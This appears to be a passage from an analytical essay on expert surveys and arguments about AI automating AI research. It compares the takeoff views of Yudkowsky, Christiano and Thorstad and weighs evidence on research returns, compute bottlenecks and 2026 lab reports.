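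The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups then had to suppose that AI systems outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects. The experts' median rose only to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. This suggests that the two groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would become that capable soon, and much less about what would follow. Under the stronger assumption that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more skeptical.

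The experts' 20% matches the ESPAI's 20% for a speedup within two years of HLMI only by coincidence. The pilot's threshold was a factor of three rather than ten, it covered progress in AI rather than in all technology, and its deadline was a calendar date that did not depend on HLMI. The experts' figure also comes from just eight people, only one of whom had a doctorate in computer science. METR calls the results suggestive and warns that some participants may have interpreted the definitions differently. The study's main value for later surveys is its method, which uses a measurable threshold and separate questions for separate conditions.

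Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies (those with the most advanced language models), and four had done so before. Nine were academics, including five PhD students. The interviewers gave everyone the same definition of an intelligence explosion: AI developing better AI in a process that eventually sustains itself without people. Nearly all participants were willing to discuss one as the natural consequence of automating AI research, though they disagreed about when it would come and how fast it would be. The academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than the researchers at frontier companies.

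The sample cannot show how large that divide is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they found through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and recruited ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. Some prominent academics are also on the other side. Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, was among the researchers and executives who warned in September 2026 that the world is not ready for an intelligence explosion (Olson, 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*).

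Still, some divide is likely. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that more than half of Anthropic's employees think AI could handle at least 80% of their present job by 2030. Only 5% of US workers think the same about theirs. Lab staff may be better informed, because they use models that outsiders have not seen. In the interview study, 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies and governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding or research for internal use. But people who expect rapid progress also have more reason to join a lab, and once there they have a financial interest in that progress.

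The main issue for the ESPAI is how many lab researchers its sample includes, and the low response from industry is a minor part of that problem. If 30% of the invited authors worked in industry and responded at 61% of the average rate, they would make up about 18% of respondents. If they were also 20 percentage points more likely than other respondents to give the argument even odds or better, restoring them to their full share would raise the overall figure by only about two percentage points. The choice of whom to invite probably matters more. "Industry" covers far more than the few frontier companies, and AI Impacts counts each author's answer equally, however close that author is to the automation of AI research. Lab researchers who published nothing at the six venues in 2022 received no invitation to the 2023 survey, so no adjustment for non-response could account for their views.

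## What the answers say about takeoff speed

Inviting more researchers from the leading AI companies would improve the sample, but it would still be unclear what the answers are evidence for. People who argue about takeoff disagree mainly about the years before machines match people at everything, and about how quickly research gets harder as it advances. None of AI Impacts' three questions directly covers either topic.

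### Yudkowsky, Christiano and Thorstad

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky distinguishes three outcomes by how much an AI gains from reinvesting its improvements. If the returns are poor, the process fizzles and life goes on mostly as before. If they are like those of today's economy, growth speeds up gradually. If they are much larger and arrive quickly, there is an explosion, which he expects. His main evidence is human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so he sees no sign that better brains became much harder to produce. An AI could also use its improved intelligence to design further improvements, which evolution could not do. He admits that this comparison is heavily simplified, and that steps that were hard for evolution need not be hard for engineers.

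Yudkowsky leans toward a local explosion, in which one project gets far ahead of the rest of the world. If returns are large enough, a seven-day lead can become too large for any competitor to close. He also thinks the explosion could start well before a machine surpasses people at everything, because an AI that is very good at computer science could improve itself while still mediocre at other things.

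Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set out the main alternative in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, which Yudkowsky answers passage by passage in a published conversation (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Christiano calls a takeoff "slow" if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This is slow only by comparison with a faster takeoff, since doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, and at 3% a year doubling takes about 23 years. He argues that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that will change the world almost as much.

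Yudkowsky replies that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact. Chimpanzees, for example, have most of the human brain's machinery but don't build spaceships. Christiano answers that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers will try to make every version useful. Yudkowsky also expects regulation to keep weaker AI systems from transforming the economy, so that world output stays on trend until the world ends abruptly. Christiano was less sure of his view and gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

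In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) rejects the premise that the other two share, that AI will greatly accelerate its own improvement. He grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that they will then improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Even an intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, so most versions of the hypothesis require faster than exponential growth. Thorstad thinks such a strong claim needs much better evidence than anyone has offered.

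Thorstad cites the 2016 and 2022 surveys in a footnote as evidence that a "nontrivial minority" of AI researchers endorse the hypothesis, but the figures he gives don't show this. One is the median 10% probability of superintelligence within two years. The median would be the same if every respondent had answered 10% and none endorsed the hypothesis. The other is that over half of respondents answered the argument question with more than 40%, but he calls that argument a weakened form of the hypothesis.

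### Which answers fit which view

The entries below are inferences from each man's arguments, not answers that any of them gave.

| | Dramatic speedup within 2 years of HLMI | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | The stated argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | High | High | Likely |
| Christiano | High or low, depending on how much of the speedup comes before HLMI | Fairly high | Likely |
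| Thorstad | Low | Low, unless "vastly cheaper" is enough | Unlikely, though it claims less than the hypothesis he attacks |

The median answer to the speedup question, 20% within two years of HLMI, may be weaker evidence against a fast takeoff than it appears, because the survey defines HLMI so strictly that most of the acceleration could happen before HLMI arrives.

Two imaginary respondents, Dana and Erik, illustrate how people who expect different takeoffs can give the same answer. Dana expects something like researcher Tom Davidson's model, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years. She expects technological progress in the five years before HLMI to run at 1.5, 2.5, 4, 6 and 8 times today's pace, and in the two years after it at 9 and 10 times. Those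 first five years would bring 22 years' worth of progress at today's pace. She answers 20% because she expects only a small further increase after HLMI. Erik expects HLMI late in the century, after decades of progress at today's pace. He also answers 20%, because he thinks factories, clinical trials and regulators will hold the pace down for years afterwards.

Dana would want governments to prepare before HLMI, while Erik sees little need to hurry. If Dana had measured the increase from today's pace, as the wording allows, she would have answered far above 20%. A question about the pace of progress before HLMI, or Christiano's test, would have distinguished their views.

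The two-year superintelligence question is a better test of Yudkowsky's scenario. An explosion lasting days would take machines past HLMI to superintelligence almost at once, no matter how early it started. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definitions, which AI Impacts lists, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Anyone who gives superintelligence within two years a 10% chance can give superintelligence within days at most 10%. So at least half of respondents thought a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense unlikely, provided they understood HLMI as defined. However, the two-year question does not distinguish a takeoff of one week from one of twenty months, and none of the questions covers whether one project or the whole economy would take off.

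The median answer to the thirty-year speedup question was 80%, which is hard to reconcile with a fizzle. It fits Christiano's view well. It is also compatible with much of what Thorstad says, because technology could advance ten times faster without machines a thousand times more intelligent than people.

### Sudden jumps

No survey question covered discontinuities, but AI Impacts had separately studied such jumps in the history of technology. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by how many years the earlier trend would have needed to make the same progress. If a record had been rising by one unit a year and a single invention raised it by 150, the jump would count as 150 years. Jumps of 10 to 100 years are classed as moderate and those of at least 100 as large. A jump is "robust" if it clearly departs from the past trend.

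Of the 38 trends the team investigated, 20 contained at least one moderate or large jump, and 15 contained a large one. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that each of these added more to some measure of technology than another century on the old trend would have. AI Impacts (2015), a page the group later updated, reports 53 further events with smaller or less robust jumps.

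These numbers are not a base rate for technology in general, because the sample favors jumps. AI Impacts (2019) reports that it began with about ninety suggestions of changes that might have been discontinuous, many of them replies to questions on Facebook and Quora. The investigation does show that very large jumps happen, so technology does not always advance smoothly.

A jump in one measure also doesn't necessarily mean a jump in anything that matters. Yudkowsky points out that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, added little to earlier AI technology and still broke the trend in Go performance. It had no noticeable effect on the world economy. This is consistent with Christiano's argument, since he predicts smooth progress in whatever developers are working hardest to improve, which he expects to be usefulness. Testing his argument against history would require comparing jumps in heavily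 optimized measures with jumps in neglected ones.

### How fast research gets harder

The argument that respondents read depends most on a premise it doesn't state, that AI will speed up research enough to make up for discoveries getting harder to find. Research uses up the easy discoveries first. Thorstad compares this to fishing in a deep pond, where the fish in the shallows are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. He argues that AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder for any researcher to make.

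An explosion is still possible even if discoveries get harder. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers whether the feedback loop could run on better software alone, with the amount of hardware fixed. By Davidson's test, progress accelerates if software doubles more than once each time total research input doubles.

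Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as good provides twice as much research effort. If each doubling in software quality needs twice as much research as the one before, every doubling takes the same time. If each needs only 1.5 times as much, each takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and progress speeds up. If each needs three times as much, each takes 1.5 times as long, and progress slows. Ideas are getting harder to find in all three cases, since each doubling needs more research than the last.

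Thorstad's example of declining research productivity passes this test easily. He notes that research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, so it took about eighteen times the effort to keep chips improving at the same rate. That is a little over four doublings of effort. At the usual rate of one doubling every two years, chips doubled about 21 times in that period, or about five times for each doubling of research effort. If chips had been doing the research, progress would have accelerated, at least until physical limits or the time it takes to build factories slowed it down. Whether progress accelerates depends on how steeply research productivity declines, and Thorstad's examples mostly show only that it does decline.

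The best-known estimates for AI software come from a 2025 report by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. In a September 2026 paper, Alan Chan and 21 co-authors, some at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, used these estimates to calculate how fast an intelligence explosion might be. GovAI, the AI governance group where Chan works, gives central values of 1.2 to 1.9 software doublings per doubling of research in three subfields of AI. At the average of these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times faster than at the start. That is well within the five years in the survey's argument, although the calculation covers only AI software progress and assumes that nothing else slows it.

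The estimates are very uncertain, and for two of the three subfields the 90% credible interval extends below 1, where progress would slow. They also come from years in which computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have depended on better hardware. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), allow for limits on how far software can improve. They estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in the same time.

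### Whether computing power limits the loop

AI researchers need computing power to run the experiments that test their ideas, so adding researchers helps little if they are all waiting for the same machines. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to an explosion driven by software.

According to a summary of Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, counting computing power as a research input with about two-thirds of the weight cuts the estimated returns roughly threefold, to below 1. When hardware is fixed, better software increases only research labor, which has the remaining third of the weight, so returns of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6. The same estimates therefore imply an explosion if computing power is left out and a slowdown if it is counted. A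 slowdown could still follow a burst of fast progress, because automation would add a huge number of researchers at the outset.

AI Impacts also asked in the 2022 survey how much less AI would have progressed over the previous decade with half as much researcher effort, and the median answer was 25%. The median was 60% when it asked how much less AI would have progressed if hardware costs had fallen fivefold instead of twentyfold. Respondents seem to have thought that computing power had mattered more than researcher effort.

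These answers cannot settle whether a tenfold speedup is possible. Suppose the pace of progress is proportional to some fixed power of research effort. If halving the effort costs 25% of progress, that power is about 0.415, and a tenfold speedup takes about 260 times the effort. GovAI estimates that one frontier company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that such companies employ, so this would be within reach. But the following formula fits the 25% answer equally well, with *L* for research labor and *C* for computing power, both set to 1 today:

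pace = (0.38 × *L*^−0.4 + 0.62 × *C*^−0.4)^−2.5

With *C* fixed at 1, no amount of labor can raise the pace above about 3.3. The two models' predictions match for half as many researchers but differ greatly for a thousand times as many.

One reader of Davidson's note on compute bottlenecks criticized the second kind of model with a thought experiment. A hypothetical world has as much computing power as ours, but one person, Bob, does all the AI research and thinks ten times more slowly than a typical AI company employee. People there could use the same kind of formula to argue that billions of superintelligent researchers would hardly improve on Bob. That would be absurd, since an ordinary company gets far more out of the same machines than he would. The cap depends on how scarce labor is at the start. A survey answer about halving the workforce gives some idea of that scarcity, but it is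 a guess about a modest change, and nobody has observed what happens when research labor grows a thousandfold on fixed hardware.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so the same hardware could support more and faster experiments as software improves. But if researchers can learn what works in the largest models only from experiments that grow with those models, the growing experiments will use up the efficiency gains. In that case, according to GovAI's reading of the limited data, a software-driven explosion would be impossible. It is still unknown whether experiments have to grow this way.

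### Evidence from 2026

The survey's argument is conditional on AI systems doing nearly all research and development, which they don't yet do even at the leading companies. GovAI cites Anthropic's figure that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026. But writing code is only part of research, and in August AI still completed only about a quarter of the company's research and development with no more than high-level supervision. GovAI concludes that the productivity gains are still too small to set off an explosion but are probably approaching the necessary level.

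Google DeepMind's experience is a test of the next step, that better AI speeds up progress in AI. In October 2026, as Decrypt reported, the company said it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The 88% figure makes the lack of a speed-up less surprising. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process becomes faster and the rest does not, the whole can become at most ten times faster. If 88% of the work still ran at human speed, doing the other 12% instantly would make the whole only 14% faster. This calculation is crude, since AI also helps with the changes that people steer, but it suggests that the company's result is weak evidence about what full automation would do. The result is stronger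 evidence against the view of people like Dana, who expect a large acceleration while people are still doing part of the work.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, gave a different impression a few weeks later. In an interview that The News International covered in late November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He and the October report could both be right. If discoveries are getting harder, AI's help may be keeping progress steady, and the feedback loop would then be working but not yet speeding progress up. But he gave no measurement, and an executive at an AI lab has reasons to present its models as powerful.

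The computing objection would be weaker if AI chose its experiments better than people do. GovAI cites early evidence that AI systems can sometimes predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking. If better choices let an AI make the same progress with half the computing power, and computing power has two-thirds of the weight in research, total research input would rise by a factor of about 1.6 with no new hardware. The gain would matter less if the skill did not carry over to experiments on the scale of the largest models.

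None of this tests the argument's last step, that faster AI research would speed up technology in general. GovAI's paper warns that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because scientific experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulation all take time. Yudkowsky, who expects far more from AI than most of the survey's respondents, similarly argued in 2021 that because scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, an AI that did it in an hour would hardly get it to patients any sooner.
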